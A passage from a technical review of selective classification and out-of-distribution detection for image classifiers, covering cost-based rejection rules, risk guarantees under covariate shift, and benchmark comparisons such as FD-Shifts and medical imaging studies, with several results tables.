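subject to accepting at least a share t of ID inputs. The constant α sets how much OOD mistakes matter. The best score is again a sum, and its weight has a simple formula:

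weight = α · t / (1 − α)

The factor t appears because selective risk divides the errors by the share of ID inputs the system accepts. That share equals t at the best solution, because a system that accepted more could reject some of its accepted inputs at random, which would let fewer OOD inputs through without changing its selective risk. With α = 0.1 and t = 0.9, the weight is 0.1, as in the earlier example.

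Narasimhan and colleagues limit the share of all inputs that the system rejects, rather than the share of ID inputs alone. Under that constraint, the weight has no such formula and depends on how common OOD inputs are.

The main negative result concerns PAC (probably approximately correct) learnability. A problem is PAC-learnable if some method, given enough examples, comes as close as desired to the best solution with as high a probability as desired. The 2024 paper proves that no method can do this for every possible pair of ID and OOD distributions from ID data alone, unless the method has only one rejection rule to choose from.

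A method trained only on photographs of cats and dogs receives the same data whether the OOD inputs will later be aeroplanes or foxes. The best rejection rule can differ between these two cases, so the training data can't determine which rule to use, however many photographs of cats and dogs it contains.

The theorem places no restrictions on the OOD distribution, which could even be designed to defeat a particular detector. It therefore doesn't rule out methods that assume something about OOD inputs, such as that their features lie far from those of the training data. But it does mean that a good result from ID data always depends on such an assumption, even if the designer doesn't state it.

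### What an unlabelled mixture adds

The positive part of the 2024 paper is a method called POSCOD, which uses labelled ID data and an unlabelled mixture of ID and OOD inputs. Like the learned version above, it trains a model to tell the two sets apart. Its main change is to the sigmoid function that turns the model's output into a probability:

probability that x came from the ID set = 1 / (1 + |a| + exp(θ · φ(x)))

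φ(x) stands for the network's features plus a constant, and the method learns both θ and a. An ordinary sigmoid has a = 0 and can come as close to 1 as the data require. That is wrong here because even a perfectly ordinary cat could have come from the mixture. If the two sets are equally large and half of the mixture is ID, then two out of three such cats come from the ID set, so the probability should never exceed 2/3. The learned value of a provides this ceiling and also reveals the share of OOD inputs in the mixture.

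The corrected formula is exact if the features of ID and OOD inputs follow normal distributions with the same spread. Otherwise it is an approximation that the designer has to check on the data. The OOD distribution also must not be a mixture that contains the ID distribution, because no method could then identify which part of the recorded data is new.

Franc and colleagues tested POSCOD with an ImageNet classifier, α = 0.5 and a mixture that was half OOD. They report the SCOD objective averaged over different values of t, in percent, where lower is better. The middle columns give the best result among their listed combinations of MSP with an existing OOD score.

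| OOD set | MSP | Best SIRC | Best weighted sum | POSCOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard | 17.47 | 16.99 | 17.40 | 6.37 |
| NINCO | 13.59 | 12.96 | 13.37 | 7.44 |
| iNaturalist | 9.35 | 7.70 | 6.76 | 4.16 |
| Textures | 12.15 | 9.54 | 6.95 | 4.38 |
| OpenImage-O | 11.05 | 9.80 | 8.66 | 6.48 |

Of the two ways to combine existing OOD scores, SIRC did better on SSB-Hard and NINCO, whose classes are close to those of ImageNet, and the weighted sum did better on the other three sets. POSCOD did far better than both on all five, but it was trained on unlabelled images from the same OOD set as the test images. The other methods were not, so much of POSCOD's lead probably comes from the extra data.

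A separate test gives better evidence for the theory itself. Franc and colleagues learned the ratio from labelled ID and OOD examples, which a real system would rarely have. On SSB-Hard, the ratio alone scored 14.14 and MSP alone scored 17.47. Their weighted sum did better, at 6.10, because the two rules failed on different inputs.

With the same two scores and its default constants, SIRC got 13.24 on SSB-Hard. When the researchers tuned both methods on the test data, SIRC got 6.59 and the weighted sum 5.88. On NINCO, tuned SIRC did slightly better than the weighted sum, at 6.61 against 6.67. Most of SIRC's disadvantage therefore came from its default constants, which Xia and Bouganis had chosen for other kinds of second score, and not from multiplying the scores instead of adding them.

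### Where the rule breaks down

The cost-based rule depends on p, the share of OOD inputs, which designers usually don't know. Xia and Bouganis note that a practitioner can choose the relative costs but can't control this share. With the costs from the earlier example, the weight is 0.008 if 1% of inputs are OOD, 0.09 if 10% are and 0.8 if 50% are. The rule would accept the blurred animal at 1% but reject it at 10% and 50%.

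The 2024 formulation avoids p by measuring errors on ID inputs and acceptances of OOD inputs separately, so the best rule for a given α stays the same when OOD inputs become more common. But the user still has to choose α, and a sensible choice depends on p if the user cares about the total number of wrong answers. A system that accepts 10% of OOD inputs makes one such mistake per 1,000 inputs when 1% are OOD, and 50 when half are.

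POSCOD allows the share of OOD inputs to differ between the recorded mixture and later use, but changes in the kind of OOD input are harder to handle because the method learns the ratio for the OOD inputs in the recording. If a system receives foxes in its first month and aeroplanes in its second, the ratio learned from the first month may work poorly in the second. POSCOD also assumes that the ID inputs in the recording follow the training distribution. If the recording contains many red-lit cats, the method may treat them as OOD even though they still have a valid label.

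The scale of each estimate also matters when a rule adds them. Doubling a single score and its threshold doesn't change a detector's decisions, but doubling one term of a sum can change the order of the inputs. With a weight of 0.1 on the ratio, an input with a risk of 0.12 and a ratio of 0.5 has a total of 0.17, and the rule accepts it. If the estimated ratio is twice the true one, the total is 0.22 and the rule rejects it. Doubling every ratio estimate doesn't change the AUROC for ID against OOD, so a good result on an OOD benchmark doesn't show that a score is suitable for the sum.

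Calibration matters here for the same reason. It did little to improve the ranking of ID errors in experiments by Zhu and colleagues, but this rule needs a risk that is comparable with the weighted ratio. If an overconfident network gives the hidden-face cat an MSP of 0.90 when the true probability is 0.70, the total falls from 0.31 to 0.11 and the rule accepts a picture it should reject. Changing the threshold can correct an error that affects every total equally, but not one that distorts the balance between the two terms.

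A designer who has only ID data can't check that balance, which is a practical reason to prefer SIRC. Its constants can be set without OOD examples, and a useless second score worsens its performance only a little. The weighted sum becomes more attractive once the designer has recorded enough real inputs to estimate the ratio.

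## Does unfamiliarity matter when the input still has a correct label?

The combined rule for new classes penalises unfamiliar inputs because any answer to a new-class input is wrong. That reason doesn't apply under covariate shift, because the input still has a correct label. An unfamiliar appearance, such as that of the red-lit cat, then matters only as evidence that the prediction may be wrong.

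### Why the source drops out

In its pure form, covariate shift changes how often each input occurs but leaves the label probabilities for that input alone:

Pₒᵤₜ(y | x) = Pᵢₙ(y | x) for every x, although Pₒᵤₜ(x) ≠ Pᵢₙ(x)

If 70% of the pictures that look exactly like the hidden-face cat show cats in the training distribution, 70% of them do in the new distribution too. The conditional risk, risk(x), is therefore the same for both sources. Let p again be the share of OOD inputs, and let a wrong answer cost 1 and a rejection c. The expected costs at x are proportional to

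answer: [(1 − p) · Pᵢₙ(x) + p · Pₒᵤₜ(x)] · risk(x)

reject: [(1 − p) · Pᵢₙ(x) + p · Pₒᵤₜ(x)] · c

The brackets cancel and leave Chow's rule, which accepts x if risk(x) ≤ c. Neither p nor the likelihood ratio affects the decision. Rejecting an input solely because of its source, as a perfect OOD detector does, would only discard correct predictions.

This result requires the true risk, and a real system has only an estimate such as 1 − MSP. Training fits that estimate where the training data are dense, so it may be far off elsewhere. Suppose an engineer could count the errors among inputs that have the same MSP:

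| MSP | Error rate, familiar inputs | Error rate, unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 8% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 35% |
| 0.70 | 30% | 45% |

With c = 0.2, the system should accept a familiar input with an MSP of 0.90 and reject an unfamiliar input with the same MSP. But it should accept an unfamiliar input with an MSP of 0.99. Unfamiliarity raises the confidence that the system should require. If the two columns of error rates matched, unfamiliarity would make no difference. Whether they match depends on the classifier and the shift, so only experiments can determine it.

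### When the label probabilities change too

The looser definition of covariate shift used earlier allows the label probabilities for a given input to change, so the input's source can matter even to an ideal classifier. *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) also uses this definition.

OCTMNIST, for example, is a collection of retinal scans in four classes. According to *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026), 47% of its training scans are normal and 8% show drusen, which are deposits under the retina. In the test set, all four classes are equally common. Suppose a scan looks equally typical of a normal retina and of drusen, and rules out the other two classes. Its chance of showing drusen is 0.080 / (0.080 + 0.472), or about 14%, in the training distribution and 50% in the test set. Answering "normal" for the same scan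 is therefore more than three times as likely to be wrong in the test set.

Kalita and Singh's networks misclassified at least a third of the test scans, but small edits to a scan rarely changed their predictions. Correcting for the class frequencies closed about 40% of the gap between this stability and the networks' accuracy. A detector that examines one scan at a time can easily miss a change in class frequencies, because no individual scan has to look unusual.

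### What a risk guarantee covers

The strongest case for watching the distribution comes from the way an operator sets the threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee rests on an upper bound on the true error rate. Suppose a threshold accepts m labelled examples and the classifier gets k of them wrong. The bound U is the error rate at which k or fewer errors would occur with probability δ:

Σ from i = 0 to k of C(m, i) · Uⁱ · (1 − U)ᵐ⁻ⁱ = δ

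C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i examples out of m. If the true error rate were above U, a sample with so few errors would occur with probability below δ.

Suppose an MSP threshold of 0.90 accepts 800 of 1,000 validation images, and 8 of the accepted predictions are wrong. The observed error rate is 1.0%. With δ = 0.05, U is about 1.8%, so the threshold meets a target of 2%. With 10 errors, the observed rate would be only 1.25%, but U would be about 2.1% and the threshold would fail.

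Testing many thresholds raises the chance that one passes by luck, so δ has to be divided among them. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) compares 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size, and uses δ = 0.05/315 for each. To certify a 5% error target at that level, a threshold must accept at least 171 examples with no errors, or at least 220 with one error. A good threshold may therefore fail certification if the validation set is small.

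The bound applies to the long-run error rate, not to individual images, and it is no longer guaranteed when the distribution changes. The next table continues the example with 2,000 inputs from a changed distribution and the same threshold of 0.90.

| MSP | Validation: errors / inputs | Harder mix, same accuracy at each MSP | Harder mix, lower accuracy at each MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 or more | 3 / 600 | 3 / 600 | 18 / 600 |
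| 0.90 to 0.99 | 5 / 200 | 15 / 600 | 72 / 600 |
| Below 0.90 | Rejects 200 | Rejects 800 | Rejects 800 |
| Coverage | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Selective risk | 1.0% | 1.5% | 7.5% |

If only the mix of inputs changes, the system handles most of the shift by abstaining more often at the same fixed threshold, and its selective risk stays below 2%. If accuracy at a given maximum softmax probability also falls, the risk rises to 7.5%, almost four times the target. Coverage is 60% in both cases, so an operator who watches only the confidence scores can't tell them apart. This is a good reason to add a signal about where inputs come from, or to label a sample of recent inputs.

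Even a perfectly accurate risk estimate would not preserve the 2% guarantee under every pure covariate shift. If MSP equalled the true probability of being right, a threshold of 0.90 would guarantee only a selective risk of at most 10%, because every new input could have an MSP of exactly 0.90. A threshold of 0.98 would guarantee at most 2% for any mix of inputs, but would lower coverage.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, suggest statistical tests for detecting shift and importance weighting for correcting it. Importance weighting counts each validation example according to how much more common it is in the new distribution:

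new selective risk = Eᵢₙ[w(x) · ℓ · g(x)] / Eᵢₙ[w(x) · g(x)], where w(x) = Pₙₑw(x) / Pᵢₙ(x)

In the middle case, inputs with an MSP of at least 0.99 get a weight of 0.5, and those between 0.90 and 0.99 get 1.5. The estimate is (3 × 0.5 + 5 × 1.5) / (600 × 0.5 + 200 × 1.5) = 1.5%, which is correct. The same weights would give 1.5% in the last case, where the true risk is 7.5%. Weights based on confidence alone don't account for a change in the kind of image at each confidence level, so they have to depend on the image itself. If the validation set has no red-lit cats, reweighting can't estimate how the classifier performs on them.

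### How much does shift harm the ranking?

An error rate under shift combines two problems, a less accurate classifier and a worse ranking of its predictions. Rabanser and Papernot try to isolate the ranking by comparing a selective classifier with an "oracle" that accepts all of the classifier's correct predictions before any wrong ones. If the classifier's overall accuracy is a and its coverage is c, the oracle's selective accuracy is

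1 if c ≤ a, and a / c if c > a

With a classifier that is 80% accurate, the oracle can answer 80% of inputs without an error. At 90% coverage, its accuracy is 0.80 / 0.90, or 88.9%. If the real system is 84% accurate at that coverage, its gap to the oracle is 4.9 percentage points.

Rabanser and Papernot derive an upper bound on this gap with five parts:

gap ≤ label noise + approximation error + ranking error + sampling error + optimisation error and shift

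Label noise is uncertainty that no classifier could remove, and approximation error reflects the limits of the chosen model. Ranking error is the accuracy lost because the score accepts the wrong inputs, and sampling error comes from a finite test set. The remaining error comes from imperfect training and from differences between the training and test distributions. The contribution of this shift is bounded by the largest difference between a function's average under one distribution and its average under the other, over all functions in a chosen class. The actual harm can be smaller than this bound. For example, a new camera could change every image considerably without causing any more errors.

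In their experiments, the gap to the oracle did grow with the severity of the shift, and the networks made confident errors that abstention didn't remove. The experiments used CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 corruptions such as noise, blur and fog to CIFAR-10 images at five severities, and Camelyon17, a cancer detection dataset whose test images come from a different hospital system than its training images.

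However, the gap can widen just because accuracy falls, even if the confidence score is no worse. For a classifier with accuracy a, a random ranking has selective accuracy a at every coverage, and the area between its curve and the oracle's is −a · ln(a). This area is 0.049 for a classifier that is 95% accurate and 0.179 for one that is 80% accurate, although the ranking is equally useless in both cases.

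Heng and Soh correct for this by dividing the area by that of a random ranking, so 0 means a perfect ranking and 1 a random one. For an ordinary ResNet-50 with MSP, this normalised value was 0.248 on ImageNet and 0.196 on a mixture of ImageNet and sketches of the same classes. Their figures imply that the unadjusted area grew from about 0.057 to 0.069, so the gap to the oracle widened even though the ranking improved relative to chance. Part of the improvement probably comes from the mixture itself, because it is relatively simple to rank easy photographs above difficult sketches. Rabanser and Papernot's curves show that selective prediction becomes less reliable under shift, but not how much of the decline comes from worse confidence scores.

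They also tested ways to improve the ranking on CIFAR-100 images without shift. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant, improved calibration but barely changed the gap. It can reverse the order of two inputs but usually leaves most of the ranking unchanged. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks reduced the gap more because it changed which predictions received high confidence.

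### Comparing right predictions with wrong ones

Kamath, Jia and Liang studied a related problem for text in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020). Their question-answering system received both familiar and unfamiliar questions and was overconfident on the unfamiliar ones. They trained a second model to predict the system's errors, and found that examples of the system's behaviour on unfamiliar questions helped even when the test questions came from a different domain. As in the convention that Averly and Chao later proposed, the second model's target was error, and a question's source served only as evidence of it.

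In 2024, Liang, Peng and Sun examined selective classification under both covariate and new-class shift. Heng and Soh adopt that work's confidence score, the margin between the two largest logits. The margin needs no temperature scaling because dividing all logits by the same constant doesn't change how it ranks inputs.

Heng and Soh's own scores start from a likelihood ratio, but it differs from the OOD-to-ID ratio used so far. Let p_c(x) be the density of inputs that the classifier gets right and p_w(x) the density of those it gets wrong. With an overall accuracy of a, the odds that a prediction is right are

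(1 − risk(x)) / risk(x) = a / (1 − a) × p_c(x) / p_w(x)

If the classifier is 80% accurate and the density at an input is twice as high among right predictions as among wrong ones, the odds that the prediction is right are 4 × 2 = 8 to 1, or about 89%. Ranking inputs by this density ratio, p_c/p_w, is equivalent to ranking them by conditional risk, so the optimal rule is still Chow's. The new form provides a way to estimate that ranking from the network's features.

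One of their scores, Δ-KNN, works in three steps:

1. Run the classifier on labelled training examples and separate those it gets right from those it gets wrong.
2. Measure the distance u from the new input to its k-th nearest right example, and the distance v to its k-th nearest wrong example.
3. Compute log(v) − log(u), and accept the input if the result is high enough.

In practice, the score averages the logarithms over the k nearest examples in each group, with k between 25 and 50. A companion score, Δ-MDS, makes the same comparison with Mahalanobis distances.

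The subtraction removes much of the effect of unfamiliarity. An input with u = 0.5 and v = 1 scores log(2), or 0.69. An input with u = 2 and v = 4 gets the same score, although it is four times as far from both groups. An ordinary KNN detector would rank the second input much lower because it is farther from the training data. A red-lit cat can therefore pass Δ-KNN if it is closer to pictures the classifier got right than to those it got wrong.

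Heng and Soh prove that these scores are optimal under certain assumptions. But optimality under shift depends on the densities of the inputs the system will receive, while the method estimates both densities from training examples. Evidence that the scores work under shift therefore has to come from tests.

The table gives the mean AURC of a large CLIP model, a large supervised network called EVA, and an ordinary ResNet-50. Lower values are better. The mean is taken over ImageNet and three mixtures, each combining ImageNet with newly collected photographs, sketches or heavily corrupted images.

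| Score | CLIP | EVA | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.115 | 0.054 | 0.165 |
| Logit margin | 0.074 | 0.041 | 0.162 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.139 | 0.056 | 0.399 |
| KNN distance | 0.131 | 0.056 | 0.364 |
| Δ-MDS | 0.078 | 0.042 | 0.211 |
| Δ-KNN | 0.073 | 0.043 | 0.253 |
| Δ-MDS plus margin | 0.065 | 0.039 | 0.158 |
| Δ-KNN plus margin | 0.064 | 0.040 | 0.160 |

Plain distance did worse than MSP on all three networks. Comparing distances to right and wrong examples helped a lot, and adding the margin gave the best averages. But the margin alone accounted for most of the improvement over MSP on CLIP and EVA. MSP may also be a weak baseline for CLIP, since its AURC on ImageNet matched that of the largest logit.

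The gains were small on ResNet-50 and disappeared on the mixture with sketches, where MSP had an AURC of 0.234, compared with 0.241 for Δ-MDS plus margin and 0.243 for Δ-KNN plus margin. The gains on text were also small. On product reviews under covariate shift, adding Δ-MDS to MSP lowered the AURC from 0.139 to 0.136, while Mahalanobis distance alone had 0.222.

Measuring unfamiliarity did help EVA with sketches. On ImageNet alone, MSP did better than both plain distances, with an AURC of 0.033 against 0.040. With sketches mixed in, MSP did worse, at 0.082 against 0.073 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.072 for KNN. One would expect this if EVA is overconfident on sketches. MSP remained better than both distances on the other two mixtures.

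Heng and Soh also used unfamiliarity as evidence, though less obviously, in their setup for CLIP, which compares an image with a text description of each class. They described each class as "a real, high-quality, clear and clean photo", expecting this wording to lower CLIP's confidence on sketches and corrupted images, where it makes more errors. The wording slightly improved the results.

### Does distance or stability add to confidence?

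Two studies from 2026 tested whether adding another signal improves on softmax confidence alone. Gogulapati trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and measured the distance from each image's features to the average features of its predicted class, computing the averages only from correctly classified images. A logistic regression then predicted errors from MSP, entropy and this distance.

| Score | AUROC, right against wrong |
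|---|---|
| MSP | 92.3% |
| Entropy | 92.3% |
| MSP and entropy | 92.4% |
| MSP, entropy and distance | 88.1% |
| Distance | 82.2% |

Adding distance made the ranking worse and reduced how many images the system could accept under a risk guarantee. With 1,000 calibration images and a 5% risk target, entropy accepted 84.8% of test images with an observed error rate of 2.05%, while the combination of all three signals accepted 80.6% with an error rate of 2.21%. With 250 calibration images, neither distance nor the three-signal combination could be certified to meet the 5% target.

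An extra signal need not hurt this much, since a model can learn to ignore it. Gogulapati fitted the combination on 1,000 images with only 76 errors, and logistic regression maximises the likelihood of the error labels, not ranking quality. The experiment used one network, one training run and a simple distance that ignores correlations between features. It included no shifted images, so it can't show whether distance would help with unfamiliar ones.

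Kalita and Singh measure stability instead of distance. They apply six mild changes to an image, such as a two-degree rotation, slight blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score combines how often the predicted label stays the same with how little the confidence changes.

A simple inequality explains why this adds so little on ordinary images. Let Δ be the change in the logit vector after an edit. The predicted label can change only if

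logit margin ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖

If the margin is 3 and the logit vector moves by a distance of 1.5, the right side is 2.12, which is below the margin, so the label can't change. The unedited image's logits already give the margin, so stability can add information only if, among images with the same original logits, the logits of misclassified images tend to move differently from those of correctly classified ones.

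On unedited test images, the size of the logit change hardly separated right from wrong predictions at a fixed margin, with an AUROC of only 0.515. Across 16 combinations of dataset and convolutional network, the consistency score's AUROC for catching errors averaged 0.057 lower than MSP's, and the score took 8 to 15 times as much computation. Averaging the predictions over several versions of an image worked better than measuring their disagreement. For networks trained directly on CIFAR-10, the averaged confidence reached an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for MSP.

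Consistency became useful when the original confidence was misleading. On CIFAR-10-C images with added noise, it caught errors better than the margin did, and its advantage grew with the network's overconfidence. It also separated clean images from adversarial ones with an AUROC of 0.83 when each pixel value could change by at most 2/255. MSP had an AUROC of 0.37, worse than chance, because the attacks tended to raise the network's confidence. (This is a test of source, since it asks whether someone has altered the image.)

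The gain on noisy images did not extend to other types of shift that were absent from the data used to fit the combined score. A designer who expects sensor noise has a reason to add a consistency check, but a good result on noise is not evidence that the check will help with fog or images from a new hospital's scanner.

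## How do detectors rank when they are judged by classification failures?

A score that helps with one kind of shift may fail on another, so a fair comparison has to cover many kinds. It also has to count the classifier's own errors. FD-Shifts, the benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues, does both. No specialised method in the benchmark beat softmax confidence across the whole range of tests, although some did better on new classes.

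### The complaint about OOD benchmarks

Papers on OOD detection usually present it as a way to catch a classifier's failures. Jaeger and colleagues object that the experiments instead test whether a score indicates where an input came from. The experiments count a detector as correct when it accepts the hidden-face cat, even though the classifier calls it a dog. Jaeger and colleagues consider this test reasonable for anomaly detection, where there may be no classifier and no labels. But in most OOD papers, researchers train a classifier, so they could check its errors directly.

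They also object to the choice of test inputs. OOD benchmarks consist almost entirely of new classes. Researchers have made them harder by choosing new classes near the training data, but the benchmarks leave out inputs that are even nearer, such as a blurred photograph of a known class. Studies of misclassification detection usually test only ID inputs. Researchers who study classifier accuracy had already built many datasets with realistic covariate shifts, but hardly anyone had used them to test confidence scores.

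### How FD-Shifts works

FD-Shifts trains classifiers on six datasets. Three are the familiar CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. The others are Camelyon17, iWildCam (wildlife photographs from automatic cameras) and BREEDS (ImageNet photographs grouped into broad classes). Jaeger and colleagues then test each classifier on ID images and on several kinds of shift:

- Covariate shift from a new source or sub-class, such as another hospital, other cameras, or kinds of animal missing from the training set.
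- Covariate shift from the image corruptions used in CIFAR-10-C.
- New-class shift, with images from another dataset or from classes held out of training. For SVHN and iWildCam, they held out a random 40% of the classes.

The study compares MSP with scores from all the separate fields, using small convolutional networks and a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet. Its main measure is AURC.

The test for new-class shift excludes misclassified ID inputs. If these inputs counted as "accept", the test would penalize a score for rejecting them, as OOD benchmarks do. If they counted as "reject", the test would measure the detection of misclassifications as well as new classes, though it is meant only for new classes. Excluding them changes the rankings considerably. On iWildCam with the transformer, one variant of Max-Logit ranked first of nine scores by AUROC under the usual OOD protocol,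 but eighth after the exclusion. Softmax entropy rose from seventh to first.

The remaining comparison, A(C, O) in the earlier formulas, is between correct predictions and inputs from new classes. A deployed system also has to separate correct ID predictions from wrong ones, so a good result on this comparison alone is not enough to recommend a score.

### Where softmax confidence won and lost

The table shows AURC multiplied by 1,000 for the vision transformer (lower is better).

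| Trained on | Tested on | MSP | Max-Logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | ID images | 86.1 | 111 | 188 |
| iWildCam | Other cameras | 70.6 | 88.4 | 170 |
| BREEDS | Unseen sub-classes | 105 | 120 | 159 |
| Camelyon17 | Another hospital | 62.5 | 61.0 | 95.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Unseen sub-classes | 70.0 | 86.1 | 158 |
| CIFAR-100 | Corruptions | 69.0 | 79.0 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | New classes (CIFAR-10) | 238 | 226 | 219 |
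| iWildCam | New classes (held out) | 267 | 271 | 360 |
| SVHN | New classes (held out) | 147 | 146 | 124 |
| SVHN | New classes (CIFAR-100) | 53.2 | 52.0 | 49.2 |

MSP did best on ID images and on every covariate shift tested except Camelyon17, where Max-Logit was slightly ahead. Mahalanobis distance did much worse, sometimes with more than twice the average risk, though it usually did best on new classes.

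Jaeger and colleagues write that the advantage of OOD methods already disappears when new classes resemble the known ones, with SVHN as the only exception. But in their results, Mahalanobis distance ranked first of the nine transformer scores in three of the four tests of this kind and last in the fourth, iWildCam.

Whether Mahalanobis distance is a better choice than MSP depends on how often inputs come from new classes. For the CIFAR-100 transformer, Mahalanobis distance separated correct predictions from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 94.3%, compared with 91.9% for MSP. But its AUROC for separating correct from wrong ID predictions was only 83.0%, compared with 90.3% for MSP. The transformer misclassified 8.4% of ID images, so by the earlier formula for failure detection, Mahalanobis distance is the better score once more than about 20% of all inputs come from new classes. That threshold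 would be higher for a less accurate classifier.

On the convolutional networks, the detectors can be compared with methods designed to catch errors. ConfidNet adds a module that learns to estimate the probability of the true class. Deep Gamblers trains the network with an option to abstain, and DeVries and Taylor's method trains it to output its own confidence. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of the network and averages the softmax outputs from 50 repetitions.

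| Test | MSP | MSP with dropout | ConfidNet | Deep Gamblers | DeVries and Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ID | 5.62 | 5.23 | 5.32 | 5.39 | 5.22 |
| iWildCam, ID | 62.3 | 52.6 | 143 | 101 | 95.8 |
| CIFAR-100, unseen sub-classes | 230 | 217 | 232 | 376 | 241 |
| Camelyon17, ID | 10.1 | 6.93 | 5.04 | 4.08 | 33.8 |
| Camelyon17, another hospital | 143 | 151 | 132 | 218 | 282 |

The methods performed almost equally on CIFAR-10, a dataset researchers often use to develop them, but differed widely on other datasets. Deep Gamblers had the lowest AURC on ID scans from Camelyon17, less than half of MSP's, but it did much worse than MSP on scans from another hospital. ConfidNet beat MSP on both sets of scans, but its AURC on iWildCam was more than twice MSP's. So no method beat softmax confidence across the whole range of tests, though some did on individual datasets.

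FD-Shifts also tested whether epistemic uncertainty identifies unfamiliar inputs. Jaeger and colleagues used Monte Carlo dropout to compute both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty did better on ID images, as expected, but epistemic uncertainty did not do better under shift.

### A rounding error in the baseline

Some published comparisons may have understated how well MSP performs because of rounding. In the usual 32-bit format, a top probability within about 0.00000003 of 1 rounds to exactly 1. These predictions then tie, so MSP can't rank them.

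Jaeger and colleagues noticed that rounding in the softmax can hurt MSP's ranking when they tried to save disk space by storing logits with less precision. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, rounding affected about 82% of the test images at 32 bits. Switching to 64 bits raised MSP's AUROC for separating correct from incorrect predictions from 85.9% to 94.9%, and cut its AURC to about a quarter of the 32-bit value. The effect on convolutional networks was marginal because they are less confident. Max-Logit avoids the problem by skipping the softmax, so a paper reporting that it beats MSP on a very confident network should state the precision used.

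### Medical images

Kim, Koo and Hwang proposed a benchmark that covers both misclassified and unknown inputs, and Bernhardt, Ribeiro and Glocker compared methods for failure detection on medical images. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) cites both studies as evidence that better OOD detection doesn't necessarily improve failure detection.

Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, measured OOD detection and failure detection on the same images. They trained networks on skin photographs without rulers and on breast ultrasound images without written annotations. The OOD images contained a ruler or an annotation, which is covariate shift because neither changes the diagnosis. For the ResNet-18 networks, the table gives the AUROC for separating ID from OOD images, then the AUROC for separating correct from incorrect classifications.

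| Score | Skin: OOD / failures | Breast: OOD / failures |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 49.3% / 64.0% | 55.8% / 66.3% |
| Energy | 48.5% / 63.6% | 57.6% / 69.8% |
| DICE | 68.5% / 67.8% | 58.0% / 70.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 76.9% / 62.1% | 77.1% / 52.7% |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 80.7% / 61.7% | 77.4% / 53.9% |

Mahalanobis distance found the rulers and annotations far better than MSP, which was close to chance. MSP was better at finding wrong diagnoses, by only two points on skin images but by almost 14 on ultrasound, where Mahalanobis distance was little better than chance. DICE, which removes less important connections before the output, was best at finding failures on both image types, but Anthony and Kamnitsas tuned it on OOD images and present its result as an upper bound. The test sets were small, with 250 OOD skin images, 228 OOD ultrasound images and even fewer ID images.

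To test how the artefacts affected predictions, Anthony and Kamnitsas covered each one with pixels from elsewhere in the same image and ran the network again. Some predictions were correct only when the ruler or annotation was present. The network had apparently learned patterns in the training data that the artefact happened to resemble. Its confidence on images with artefacts could be as high as on ordinary images.

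Failure detection counts such a prediction as a success. These accidental successes made up a larger share of the accepted OOD predictions after thresholding on MSP than before. They could become errors at a hospital where rulers appear with a different mix of diagnoses, and testing on the original images would not reveal this risk. Judging scores by correctness has this limit, as does any accuracy figure. Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend applying Mahalanobis distance and then MSP. In their tests, this rejected more predictions, but those that remained were more accurate and fewer involved artefacts.

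### The best score depends on the trained network

If rankings change with the dataset, a designer needs a way to predict which score will suit a new classifier. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, try to predict this from the network's features. They used several methods to train convolutional networks and vision transformers on four image datasets. They sorted OOD datasets into near, middle and far by their distance from the training data in CLIP's feature space.

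For each setting, statistical tests on the ranks identified a group of scores that were indistinguishable from the best one. For ID errors, simple scores based on the softmax output led on both convolutional networks and transformers. For near OOD inputs on convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes were strongest, and scores based on feature geometry became more competitive as the shift grew. On transformers, the leading scores mostly measured how poorly a few main directions could reconstruct an input's features.

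Their proposed explanation involves neural collapse. Late in training, the features of each class tend to shrink towards a single point, and the class averages spread out evenly. Scores that measure distances to class averages or boundaries worked better when this collapse was stronger.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then used eight measurements of collapse, taken on the training data, to predict a shortlist of scores. They fitted the predictor on networks with one architecture (VGG-13) and applied it to another (ResNet-18). Compared with always using the strongest single score, the shortlist reduced the average shortfall from the best available score by 55 to 80%. The method needs no OOD data for the new network. However, the reduction is calculated using the best score on each shortlist, and a designer would still have to work out which score that is. Both architectures are also convolutional,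 so the result doesn't show that the predictor would transfer to transformers.

### Two scores and two thresholds

FD-Shifts gives each system a single score. Li and colleagues argue that a system should use two, one for the source of an input and one for the correctness of the prediction. It accepts an input only if both scores reach their own thresholds:

s_OOD(x) ≥ τ_OOD and s_ID(x) ≥ τ_ID

Their test sets mix ID and new-class inputs. Suppose a set has 1,000 ID inputs, 800 of which the classifier gets right, and 500 new-class inputs. The system accepts 700 correct predictions, 60 wrong ID predictions and 40 new-class inputs. Precision is the share of accepted predictions that are correct, here 700/800 or 87.5%. Recall is the number of accepted correct predictions divided by all ID inputs, here 700/1,000 or 70%. The F1 score is 77.8%. No pair of scores could raise F1 above 88.9% with this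 classifier, because its 200 errors limit recall to 80%.

DS-F1 (DS stands for "double scoring") is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves. DS-AURC extends the risk-coverage curve to pairs of thresholds. Coverage here is the share of ID inputs that the system accepts. In the example, coverage is 76% and risk is 100/800, or 12.5%. Many pairs of thresholds can give the same coverage, so DS-AURC uses the pair with the lowest risk at each coverage level.

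Li and colleagues paired MSP with many OOD scores. The table gives DS-AURC multiplied by 1,000 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and a vision transformer on ImageNet.

| Score added to MSP | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
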